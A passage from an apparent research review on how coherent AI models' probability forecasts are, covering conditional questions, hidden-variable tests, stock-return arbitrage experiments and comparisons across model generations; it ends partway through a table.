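Conditional forecasts need these checks more than other forecasts because many of them never get an outcome. If a question asks whether the Senate will pass a bill given that the House passes it, and the House rejects the bill, the question is void and the forecast never gets a Brier score. When a condition has a 10% chance, about nine in ten such questions are void. People also tend to want conditional forecasts to compare options, such as two ways of funding a police force. A city can follow only one of them, so the forecast for the other can't be scored.

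Coherence checks also cover void questions, but they are weakest when the condition is unlikely, which is when void questions are most common. Suppose a model gives A a 1% chance, B a 90% chance if A happens, and both together a 0.1% chance. The first and last answers imply that B has a 10% chance if A happens, not 90%. The log-market score is still only 0.004, well below the threshold of 0.01, because A is so unlikely. A tester interested in rare conditions would do better to compare the stated conditional probability directly with P(A and B) / P(A), although rounding can badly distort a ratio of two tiny numbers.

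In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. He writes that the best of them now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because they must refund every bet when the condition fails. Models don't have this problem, and several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

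It is less clear whether those forecasts are any good. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind the best human forecasters on these questions. He gives no figures, and the institute's new benchmark was still months away.

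One of those products, from FutureSearch, forecasts an outcome twice, once supposing the condition holds and once supposing it doesn't. Its documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, explains that a single run produces both forecasts so that they stay coherent with each other. But two such forecasts can't be incoherent on their own. The rules of probability allow any pair of probabilities for a rise in wheat prices, one with a drought and one without, until someone also states the chance of a drought and the overall chance of a rise. Making the forecasts together may usefully keep their background assumptions the same, but it doesn't test their coherence.

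FutureSearch also tells users that if the two forecasts are nearly identical, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. But the model may instead have given too little weight to the condition. As with the unrelated events above, a coherence check would not distinguish between these explanations.

### Learning that A happened and making A happen

Alexander gives the example of asking, in 2025, whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if a Democratic victory does no harm, because the victory would be evidence that the economy was already bad in 2026. A bad economy would hurt the party in power and help the Democrats win, and it could easily last into 2027.

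In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) distinguish P(Y given X), the probability of Y if X happens, from P(Y given do(X)), the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen. They point out that real events can't ordinarily settle forecasts of the second kind, because only one history happens.

The product rule uses the probability of one event given that another happens, not the probability if someone made the other happen. Suppose the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of a bad economy is 60% if they win and 20% if they lose, only because a weak economy helps them. The overall chance of a bad economy is then 40%, and rigging the election for them wouldn't change it. The correct forecast for "the Democrats win and the economy is bad" is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. A model that treated the conditional question as a causal one would answer 40% instead of 60%. The test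 would then compare 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, with the 30% forecast and record a violation. Some failures of the product rule may therefore come from misinterpreting "if", even though each forecast is reasonable under the model's interpretation.

A causal question needs a different calculation. The experts Alexander spoke to suggested combining many conditional forecasts that also specify background facts, such as whether the economy was already bad and whether the country was at war. Ten yes/no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people to forecast but feasible with a model. Choosing the facts is difficult. Leaving out something that affects both the election and the economy keeps the estimate biased, while holding fixed something that the winners would change, such as tax rates, hides part of their effect. FutureSearch has a separate tool for conditions that the user controls.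 Alexander knows of no studies of how well this kind of forecasting works.

### Conditionals with a known answer

Running a simulated world many times can supply the missing outcomes. In a longer paper with the same title, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) played eight games of FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game based on *Civilization*, up to turn 60. They then continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. Twenty-four models received a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast later events, such as whether one civilization would have more territory than another. The models then received one fact about turns 61 to 90, for example that a civilization had lost three cities, and forecast again. The correct answer for the second forecast is the share of continuations in which the event happened, counting only those where the fact was true.

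Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no closer to the right answers than the old ones. None of the 24 models beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the event's average probability in the other games.

Most of the error was present before the models were given the new fact. A forecaster who knew each event's true probability at turn 60 but ignored the new fact would have had an excess Brier score of 0.015, while the models averaged 0.119. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and saw a summary of the game without a map, so they could probably have done somewhat better.

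The models handled interventions more sensibly in a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. They forecast the number of new infections, first without a vaccine and then with a sentence announcing a vaccination campaign. For 22 of 23 models, the second forecast was closer than the first to the actual number of infections with the campaign. This was an easy test, because the announcement included the vaccine's effect, a 95% cut in the chance of infection.

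Lee and colleagues compared the models' answers with the simulator but not with each other, so their results don't show whether the models updated coherently.

### Seven models and a hidden variable

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested coherence using the law of total probability. The test was motivated by Scientist AI, a system proposed by the organization LawZero. Scientist AI could answer a question either directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence. The two methods should agree, because otherwise the answer depends on how someone happens to split up the question.

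Each problem contains a short set of records and a hidden variable, which affects the answer but isn't in the records. For example, a model might have to infer from a news source's track record whether the source is careful, or from an inspection log which of three faults a pump has. In separate sessions, the model gives the probability of the target event, the probability of each value of the hidden variable, and the probability of the target event assuming each value. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The names are invented, so the models can't answer from memory. Potash generated the problems from known probabilities, so every question has an exact answer.

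One problem asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Such claims are true 30% of the time. Careful sources are right in 85% of their reports and careless ones in 55%. One source reports that the plant will close, and two report that it won't. The hidden variable is whether one of those two, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. Given everything in the records, the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. If it is, its report counts for more, and the plant has a 0.114 chance of closing. If it is careless, the chance is 0.374. The overall chance is therefore

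0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash measures violations by the log-odds residual, which is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer that its other forecasts imply. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), using natural logarithms. If a model gave all the parts correctly but put the plant's chance of closing at 0.35 instead of the implied 0.307, the residual would be log(0.35 / 0.65) − log(0.307 / 0.693), or about 0.20. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Like the log-market score, the residual is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%, so a move from 1% to 2% changes it about as much as one from 33% to 50%.

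| | Mean residual, ignoring sign | Mean gap in percentage points | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
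| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The first two columns are based on 90 problems, enough to detect only the larger differences between models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were reliably more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. DeepSeek was reliably more coherent than Haiku but didn't differ significantly from any other model. The models ran at different reasoning settings, although longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater coherence. Larger residuals were associated with larger errors.

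Errors in the total explain little of the failure. The probabilities a model gave to the possible values of the hidden variable usually totaled within two points of 100%, and rescaling them to exactly 100% lowered the mean residuals by at most 0.07.

### Unstable answers and persistent contradictions

A model can have a large residual because its answers vary from one occasion to the next or because its judgments really conflict. To separate these causes, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

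Suppose a model's residuals on one problem are +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1 under the three wordings. They average zero, so averaging the results across wordings would remove the inconsistency. On another problem, the residuals are +0.3, +0.4 and +0.5. The direct answer is higher than the other forecasts imply under every wording, so averaging leaves a residual of +0.4.

Let σ² be the variance of the residuals across the three wordings, averaged over all the problems. The rewording noise in the table is σ. Averaging three noisy residuals removes only two thirds of the variance, so Potash subtracts the remaining third:

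persistent residual = √(mean of the squared three-wording averages − σ²/3).

If the noise alone is larger than the first term, the persistent residual is zero.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, 0.26, and nearly the same noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is much larger. If a model were perfectly coherent apart from having GLM's noise, its residuals averaged over three wordings would have a typical size (root mean square) of 0.31. GLM's actual figure was about 0.33, which leaves a persistent residual of only 0.11. For Gemini, noise would explain a figure of 0.29, but the actual one was about 0.40, which leaves a persistent residual of 0.28. Asking several times and averaging the answers could therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence, but a good deal of Gemini's would remain.

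The estimates are rough because they come from only 83 sets of answers. The intervals for GLM and Gemini overlap, so the two models may differ less than their point estimates do. Claude Opus 5.5's judgments may sometimes conflict despite its estimate of 0.00, since a value as high as 0.14 is also consistent with the data. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most problems but consistently wrong on a few.

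"Persistent" also means only that a contradiction survived three very similar wordings. In every conditional question, Potash told the model to suppose that it had learned something "from a completely reliable check". A model that misunderstood this instruction would probably do so every time, and the misunderstanding would count as persistent incoherence.

The persistent part of the gap between a model's direct answers and what its other forecasts implied mostly varied from problem to problem, so a user could not remove most of it by adjusting every answer by the same amount. The average gaps were small and differed in direction between models. Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 higher on average than its other forecasts implied, while Gemini's were 0.11 lower.

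### Where the contradictions arise

Potash wrote most of the problems in two versions. One states every probability needed for the calculation. The other uses phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", which the model has to interpret. Coherence is a fair standard for both versions because it compares a model's answers only with each other.

The hardest family uses linked claims. In one example, the claims are that a fictional publisher has its headquarters in a certain building, that it publishes the books of an author named Corwin Ashby, and that those books cover subjects such as the Cold War. The target is that all three claims are true, and the hidden variable is whether the second claim is true. If the second claim is false, the target is false too, so the law of total probability reduces to the product rule. The correct probabilities are 0.487 for the second claim and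 0.939 for the target if that claim is true, which gives about 0.458 for the target overall.

| What the model must infer | Form of the evidence | Mean residual, most coherent model | Mean residual, least coherent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fault a machine has | Numbers | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Whether a source is careful | Numbers | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Which fault a machine has | Words | 0.044 | 0.275 |
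| Whether a source is careful | Words | 0.078 | 0.382 |
| Linked claims | Numbers | 0.012 | 0.376 |
| Linked claims | Words | 0.164 | 0.798 |

On problems that gave numbers and a single source or machine to judge, every model was close to perfect. This mainly shows that the models can do the arithmetic, since correctly calculated answers are automatically coherent. The two groups also have only five problems each.

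Verbal evidence alone raised residuals only moderately. Gemini's mean residual was 0.08 when it diagnosed faults from verbal descriptions, but 0.64 when it judged linked claims from them. Haiku's rose from 0.11 to 0.80. Linked claims raised some models' residuals even when the problem supplied all the numbers. Real forecasting questions rarely state probabilities and often depend on several things all being true, so the last row is probably the best guide to how these models would behave outside the test.

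Errors on linked claims went in both directions. On the versions with numbers, Haiku rated the conjunction too high relative to its parts, which resembles the human conjunction error. On the verbal versions, Gemini rated the conjunction too low.

### Two answers that confused doing with seeing

Potash's remaining problems are about interventions. In one, a laboratory has tested 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians chose whether to charge each battery slowly or fast, and the records show how many kept more than 80% of their capacity:

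| Production line | Charged slowly | Charged fast |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 110 of 139 | 3 of 23 |
| Newer | 22 of 57 | 36 of 81 |

The question is how likely a battery picked at random from all 300 would be to keep its capacity if somebody charged it slowly. Of the 196 batteries that technicians charged slowly, 132 (67%) kept their capacity. That figure is too high because most of those batteries came from the older line, where slow charging worked much better. The older line made 54% of all the batteries, so the right answer is 0.54 × 110/139 + 0.46 × 22/57, or about 0.605. This calculation, called the back-door adjustment, weights each line by its share of all the batteries instead of its share of the slowly charged ones.

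DeepSeek answered 0.6735, or 132/196. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 0.375, or 39/104, when the right answer was 0.275. In separate sessions, both models had correctly given all the numbers needed for the right answer, which were each line's share of the batteries and its success rate under each kind of charging. But they answered the question about charging a battery as though it were about finding one already charged. The residuals were 0.30 and 0.46.

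These were the only two such mistakes among the seven models' 70 intervention answers to the shared problems. But the problems provide all the counts and specify that the production line is the only thing that affected both the charging and the result. A question about an election and the economy provides neither kind of information, so such mistakes could be much more common on questions like that.

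## Many linked events, and the effect of context

The earlier example of three mutually exclusive events at 50% each was coherent in pairs but incoherent as a group. The same can happen with events that don't exclude each other. Suppose a forecaster gives stocks, gold and the dollar each a 50% chance of rising next month, and each pair a 10% chance of both rising. Each pair is coherent. For stocks and gold, the forecasts imply a 10% chance that both rise, 40% that only stocks do, 40% that only gold does, and 10% that neither does.

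The forecasts for the three pairs can't all be right. Each asset either rises or doesn't, so at least two of the three must do the same thing. But the forecasts give each pair only a 20% chance of doing the same thing, so the chance that at least one pair matches is at most 60%, when it should be 100%.

To exploit this, a bettor sells the forecaster a ticket on each asset for 50 cents and buys a ticket on each pair for 10 cents. That leaves the bettor holding $1.20 before any ticket pays out:

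| Assets that rise | Bettor pays on single tickets | Bettor collects on pair tickets | Bettor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $1.20 |
| One | $1 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Two | $2 | $1 | $0.20 |
| Three | $3 | $3 | $1.20 |

The sure profit is 20 cents on six tickets, or 0.033 per unit staked. Bets on only two of the assets can't guarantee a profit. *A Proof of Specker's Principle* (2023) traces the starker case, with mutually exclusive events, to a fable Ernst Specker published in 1960 about suitors who must predict which of three boxes hold a gem.

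Checking only a few forecasts at a time can miss errors that appear when more are checked together. If ten candidates compete for one job and a forecaster gives each of them 20%, any five add up to 100%, so a test of five or fewer finds nothing wrong. A bettor can make a sure profit of 0.033 per unit staked using six of the candidates, and 0.10 using all ten. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that a bettor's sure profit never shrinks when they can combine more statements, and that they are certain to find the full amount only when they can use all of them. Small checks therefore give a lower limit on a model's incoherence.

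The same caution applies to probabilities read from inside a model. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of 12 models to estimate whether each model treats a statement as true, false or neither. When they compared statements in pairs, the median adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. These adjustments are small, but Dies and colleagues point out that passing pairwise tests doesn't establish that a single probability distribution fits all the statements.

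### One hundred stock-days

Paleka and colleagues separately score ten kinds of small question sets. Andrews and Sarkar instead put every answer about a stock into one linear program, which finds any contradiction among the answers.

They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 stock-days. The prompt lists the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but doesn't name the company. The model answers the 14 questions about the next day's return in separate sessions. Four questions concern a single range, six combine two ranges, and four combine three.

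Every session begins with the instruction that the model is a probabilistic forecaster. Andrews recommends fixing the role this way because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

The study collected 365,100 answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released ten days before the sample period began, gave 345,500 of them. Fourteen other models each answered only the basic 1,400 questions. Andrews and Sarkar picked GPT-OSS-120B partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials, and it proved to be the most coherent of the 15. All the experiments below used this model, so coherence could fall much further than it could rise.

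Over five runs of the basic questions, the mean guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% interval of 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15, and at least 0.01 on 6. The 15 stock-days with the largest profits account for at least half of the total profit. The mean is about forty times what rounding can produce, so rounding alone can't explain the incoherence. The incoherence is still small, since on average the answers could be made coherent by changing each one by no more than about 0.2 percentage points.

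The stock example from the section on scoring gives a clue about the cause. The three contradictory answers were 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, or 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths. Since the prompt shows sixty returns, the model was probably counting how many fell in each range. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their counts should add up to 49, but they add up to 47. Miscounting one return in one of the 14 answers, with the rest correct, gives a guaranteed profit of 0.0083. One such error in every four sets would produce the whole mean of 0.0021.

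This is an inference from one example, but it fits several of the results below. If it is right, we can infer little from the low score about forecasts of elections or wars, where there is nothing to count. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, roughly four times the next-day figure. An added clause about the stock's survival also made those prompts more complicated, so distance in time may not be the reason.

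### Linking two stocks or several days

In the two-stock test, the prompt shows past returns from the same date for two stocks, labeled A and B. The model answers the 14 questions about each stock and 16 more about both, such as whether A's return will land in its lowest range and B's in its highest.

The model's answers about one stock alone contradicted each other more than in the basic test, so showing it a second stock was enough to make its forecasts less coherent. Adding the 16 joint questions increased incoherence further, raising the mean profit by another 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

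With joint questions, the forecasts can be inconsistent in new ways. Suppose the model gives stock A a 16% chance of landing in its lowest range. Stock B must land in one of its own four ranges, so the four joint forecasts for that range of A must add up to 16%. If the model answers 3%, 6%, 5% and 4%, the total is 18%, and the guaranteed profit is 0.02 / 5, or 0.004.

Questions linking several days had a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar asked about up to four days at once, including whether returns would be positive on both of two days. For each number of days, the joint questions raised the profit above that from the single-day questions. Comparisons between different numbers of days are less reliable, because the prompt's introduction mentions how many days it covers, and this alone changed the answers. Next-day forecasts were more coherent when the introduction mentioned three days than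 when it mentioned two.

Adding questions can't lower the guaranteed profit, so part of these increases could come from the number of questions alone. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions each, four about stock A alone and four about both stocks. In a linked set, the four joint questions all concern the same range of A, so their answers must add up to the probability of that range, as in the example above. In a dispersed set, each joint question concerns a different range of A, so each answer only has to be no higher than the probability of its range, and 3% would be acceptable for a range given 16%.

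Mean profit was 0.00097 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones. In a version with two days of one stock, the difference was 0.0021. Both differences are well outside the margin of error, so the number of questions can't explain them.

The model answered each question in its own session, with no indication of which kind of set the question belonged to, so these results don't show that linked questions confuse it. A linked set is a stricter test that exposes more of the contradictions already present in separate answers. Showing the model a second stock, by contrast, made its answers worse.

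### More information, less coherence

Four experiments changed what the model knew about the stock, while keeping the same 14 questions:

| Addition to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Significant decrease |
| Instructions to count the returns, then apply judgment | Large increase |
| The company's name | Smaller increase |
| The company's name and a news headline from that day | Large increase |

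The first result is what we'd expect if miscounting causes some of the errors, because the prompt now supplies the counts. The second may occur because the instructions, though they also recommend counting, tell the model to adjust the result using its own judgment. Proportions from a correct count are automatically coherent, but the model makes its adjustments separately in each of 14 sessions, so it may raise the probability of an event in one session without lowering that of its complement in another.

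A headline probably works the same way. News of a lawsuit is a good reason to move away from the historical frequencies, but the model estimates how far to move separately in each session. The extra incoherence therefore doesn't prove that the headline made the forecasts less accurate, but it does mean that a model with more relevant information may be harder to use when several of its answers have to be consistent with each other.

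### Asking about related events together

When Andrews and Sarkar put an event and its complement into the same query, incoherence fell. When they paired events with a looser connection, such as two combinations of ranges that partly overlap, it rose. Adding a second question therefore helps only if the answer to one question directly constrains the answer to the other.

Incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 events were in one query, so most of the contradictions seem to arise because the forecasts are made in separate sessions. Pairing each event with its complement can't achieve the same result, because two pairs may each total 100% and still contradict one another.

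Newer models show a related effect with a different kind of question. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 20 character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees. The model estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, and that both are true. Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely statement from the probability of both. This difference was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher with separate questions than with a single query, across GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two reasoning settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

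A higher result doesn't always mean a contradiction. For Sonnet and for Gemini's high setting, the probability given to both statements being true was on average lower than the probability given to the less likely one, as coherence requires, even when the model answered separately. Asking for the probabilities together widened this gap.

### Asking again and averaging

Averaging repeated answers reduces random error. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers to each question before calculating the profit, incoherence fell only modestly. GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same answer on all five runs for 95% of the questions. They infer that randomness isn't the main cause of the incoherence.

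That may be too strong. If each of 14 answers has a 5% chance of varying, independently of the others, about half of all sets contain at least one that varies. Averaging also doesn't correct an occasional slip. Suppose the model gives an event 40% on all five runs, and gives its complement 60% on four runs and 65% on the fifth. The profit is zero on four runs and 0.025 on the fifth, for an average of 0.005. Averaging the answers first gives 40% and 61%, and the profit is still 0.005. Averaging helps only when errors on different runs are in opposite directions. Taking the median of the five answers would have removed this slip completely.

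Asking in the same words each time may also hide variation of the kind that Potash found by rewording questions.

### Coffee, moods and phone batteries

The last group of experiments added one of seven personal notes from the user just before the question. In one, the user has had coffee that morning, and in another, the user's phone battery is at 70%. Others mention a love of gambling, fear about the stock, optimism, or savings invested in the company. In the seventh, the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%.

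At least six of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, including the ones about coffee and the phone battery. The notes about the gut feeling and the optimism had the largest effects. Andrews and Sarkar report that irrelevant details can raise incoherence by an order of magnitude, which would raise the mean profit to about 0.02.

A small shift is enough to do this. Suppose the four ranges have a 25% chance each, and the number 70 moves every answer one twentieth of the way toward 70%. Each answer rises to 27.25%, a change hardly anyone would notice, but the total rises to 109%. The guaranteed profit is then 0.09 / 4, or 0.0225, about ten times the mean in the basic test.

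Jhang's results make a pull of roughly this size plausible. In another of Jhang's experiments, models estimated factual quantities after seeing a number that supposedly came from an unrelated random-number generator. On an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate moved fully with it, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.04 and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 0.95. The comparison is loose because the index uses a logarithmic scale and the questions weren't about probabilities. Still, a model that seems almost unaffected by irrelevant numbers can be sensitive enough to them to give incoherent forecasts.

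Longer reasoning may not reduce the influence of irrelevant numbers on a model's answers. It didn't in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tested seven models. When the models were told to restate every number in the prompt before answering, the influence fell on all five test items, but the drop was small and just short of statistical significance.

A pull toward a number can't explain the effect of mentioning coffee, and it only partly explains the effect of mentioning moods. Some of the notes might reasonably change a forecast, since a user who is optimistic about a stock may know something. But a coherent forecaster who used this information would raise the chance of a gain and lower the chance of a loss by the same amount. The increase in incoherence shows that the model didn't adjust its answers this way.

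Dragonevskiy offers one possible reason why context has so much influence. Suppose two equally prolific authors write the training text, and one always asserts a claim that the other always denies. If the first author writes 60% of the formal text and the second writes 60% of the casual text, a model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 60% after a formal question and 40% after a casual one. Both are correct predictions of the text, so more data of the same kind wouldn't change them. But the user's style has no bearing on whether the claim is true, and a bettor who buys a ticket on the claim at 40 cents in the casual style and sells it at 60 cents in the formal style makes a certain profit of 20 cents.

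In Andrews and Sarkar's experiments, all 14 questions in a set came with the same note. Real users write in different styles and add different remarks, so the answers they get could disagree more. Dragonevskiy's measurements, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, are some evidence for this. Within one question format, the models' probabilities were close to coherent, but bets that combined different formats, or a statement and its negation, earned a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

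## Newer models and reasoning training

Many of the violations described so far come from small models or ones their developers have since replaced. Newer models might do better because they know more and make fewer mistakes, because they reason at length before answering, or because their developers trained them on forecasting questions. Published comparisons usually change at least two of these factors at once, and often the questions too, so a newer model's lower violation score rarely shows what caused the improvement.

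### Models from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and its successor, GPT-4. Paleka and colleagues note that both models gave contradictory forecasts on checks as simple as negation. Those results are hard to compare with later ones because the questions were only one sentence long and most checks had their own scoring formula.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 on longer questions. The table gives the share of question sets that three of them failed, meaning sets with a log-market arbitrage score of at least 0.01:

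| Check | o1-mini, website questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o-mini, news questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% | 36% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 88% | 66% |
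| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 85% | 65% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 27% | 35% |
| Average score, all checks | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

The first two columns show how much failure rates depend on the questions. On the Cond check, o1-mini's two rates differ by more than many models' rates differ from each other, so we can learn little about which model is more coherent by comparing failure rates on different questions.

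The two columns for news questions give the fairest comparison, although the question sets may not be identical. OpenAI trained o1-mini to work through a problem before answering, while GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary chat model from the same year, apparently answered straight away. The reasoning model did worse. It failed more often on seven of the ten checks, and its average score was twice as high.

Reasoning did seem to help with conditional probabilities. GPT-4o-mini failed 88% of Cond sets and 85% of the three-event chains, while o1-mini failed 66% and 54%. This may be because a model that works out the chance of "A and B" in steps will often estimate the chance of A, then the chance of B given A, and multiply them, as the check requires.

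The rest of o1-mini's failures look more like instability than bad logic. On the news questions, it failed 53% of paraphrase sets and 52% of negation sets, so asking about the opposite event produced no more failures than rewording the question. GPT-4o-mini failed 27% of paraphrase sets but 43% of negation sets, which suggests that negation itself caused some of its errors. Reasoning may have removed that problem while making the answers vary more from one session to the next.

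Some of this instability may come from the test. The models that reasoned before answering received the prompt with the backwards instruction about unlikely events. If o1-mini followed that instruction for one question in a set but not another, the two answers would contradict each other badly. A second model extracted the final number from each reply, which could also have introduced errors.

OpenAI's stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, was too expensive to test at the same scale. It answered only 50 sets per check, so a failure rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

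### The same questions a year later

The 2028 questions allow one comparison between models released in different years. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on them. This open-weight reasoning model, released in April 2025, has 8 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics card.

Qwen3-8B had an average log-market score of 0.031, compared with 0.029 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which also reasoned before answering. Both models averaged 0.172 on the frequentist metric, and each did better on five of the ten checks.

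Violations therefore didn't shrink between these two models, but a small model that anyone can download was about as coherent as one of the previous year's leading models. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams ran the models separately and may have worded their prompts differently.

### Fifteen models on one test

The newest models weren't the most coherent in the largest comparison that asked every model the same questions. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 questions about next-day stock returns. The models ranged from open models of 2025, such as Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, to Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

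GPT-OSS-120B, the open model from August 2025, was the most coherent, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, almost a hundred times as much. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by answering 50% to all 14 questions, because the probability of each of the four ranges would then have to fall from 50% to 25%.

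Chance can't explain much of the ranking. For 101 of the 105 pairs of models, the 95% interval for the difference in profit excluded zero, even though every model except GPT-OSS-120B answered each question only once. Andrews and Sarkar picked GPT-OSS-120B after early trials on other data, so a lucky result in those trials can't explain why it came first.

However, the ranking may have more to do with counting than with forecasting. GPT-OSS-120B reasons by default, so it can count how many of the 60 returns in the prompt fell in the range before it answers. Mistral Small 3.2 does not reason by default and has to give a number immediately.

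The other models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, which can mean a long calculation for one model and very little for another. Replies also had a limit of 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), and Andrews and Sarkar asked again whenever one ran over. They warn that the ranking might change under other conditions. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B has a more consistent view of the world than Claude Opus 5. A fairer test would give every model a similar amount of reasoning and use questions about events where there is nothing to count.

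Potash also gave all seven models the same questions, and found GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the most coherent. This ranking can't be combined with the one from the stock test, because that test covered 15 other models and used a different kind of question.

### Do the best forecasting agents still fail?

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, says frontier agents rarely fail simple coherence checks. This seems to conflict with a test in which every model showed some incoherence, and with *From Prompts to Posteriors*, where three models broke most rules more than half the time. The conflict may be smaller than it seems.

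The studies differ partly in what they count as a failure. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence was too small for anyone using the forecasts to notice. For a complement pair near 50%, Paleka and colleagues' threshold corresponds to a guaranteed profit of 0.05, more than twenty times GPT-OSS-120B's average. *From Prompts to Posteriors* counted violations without measuring their size. One of its examples, 50% for a Democratic president and 55% for anyone else, has a log-market score of 0.0025 and would fall well below Paleka and colleagues' threshold.

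But the threshold can't explain every violation. In the same paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance of a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan and an 88% chance of neither. That pair scores 0.079, about eight times the threshold.

Access to tools could explain more of the gap. Suppose an agent searches the web and finds a betting market that puts the chance of a blockade at 5%. Asked in another session for the chance of no blockade, it finds the same market and answers 95%. The two answers add up to 100% because they come from the same source. A model without search has to form both estimates from memory, and they can easily be inconsistent.

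This kind of coherence depends on the subject. It should be strongest for elections and interest rates, which have published odds and polls, and weakest for unusual questions where there is nothing to look up. An agent that does well on questions about elections and interest rates could still contradict itself on unusual ones.

The result also depends on the kind of check, because an agent may give an event and its complement probabilities that add up to 100% and still fail when a tester examines 14 linked answers together. FutureSearch's statement is about simple checks. The company itself looks for implausible combinations, such as the forecasts about Russia and Austria, on the assumption that simple checks no longer find much. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. The best way to settle the question would be to run the same agents with and without search on the same question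 sets and publish the forecasts.

### Larger models

There is some evidence that larger models are more coherent than smaller ones of the same generation. Zhu and Griffiths found this for early models. In the Potash test, Claude Opus 5.5's mean residual was about a third of that of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model in the same family, and the gap was far too large to be chance. But Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models or the details of how it trains them, so size may not be the only difference.

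Matta and colleagues tested models of known size and found no clear trend with size. They applied the product rule to two-step questions, such as where the director of *Jaws* was born. Under this rule, a model's confidence in the full answer should equal its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second.

| Llama model | Average gap from the product rule | Less confident on the easier question | Spread in confidence across wordings |
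|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.320 | 14% | 0.280 |
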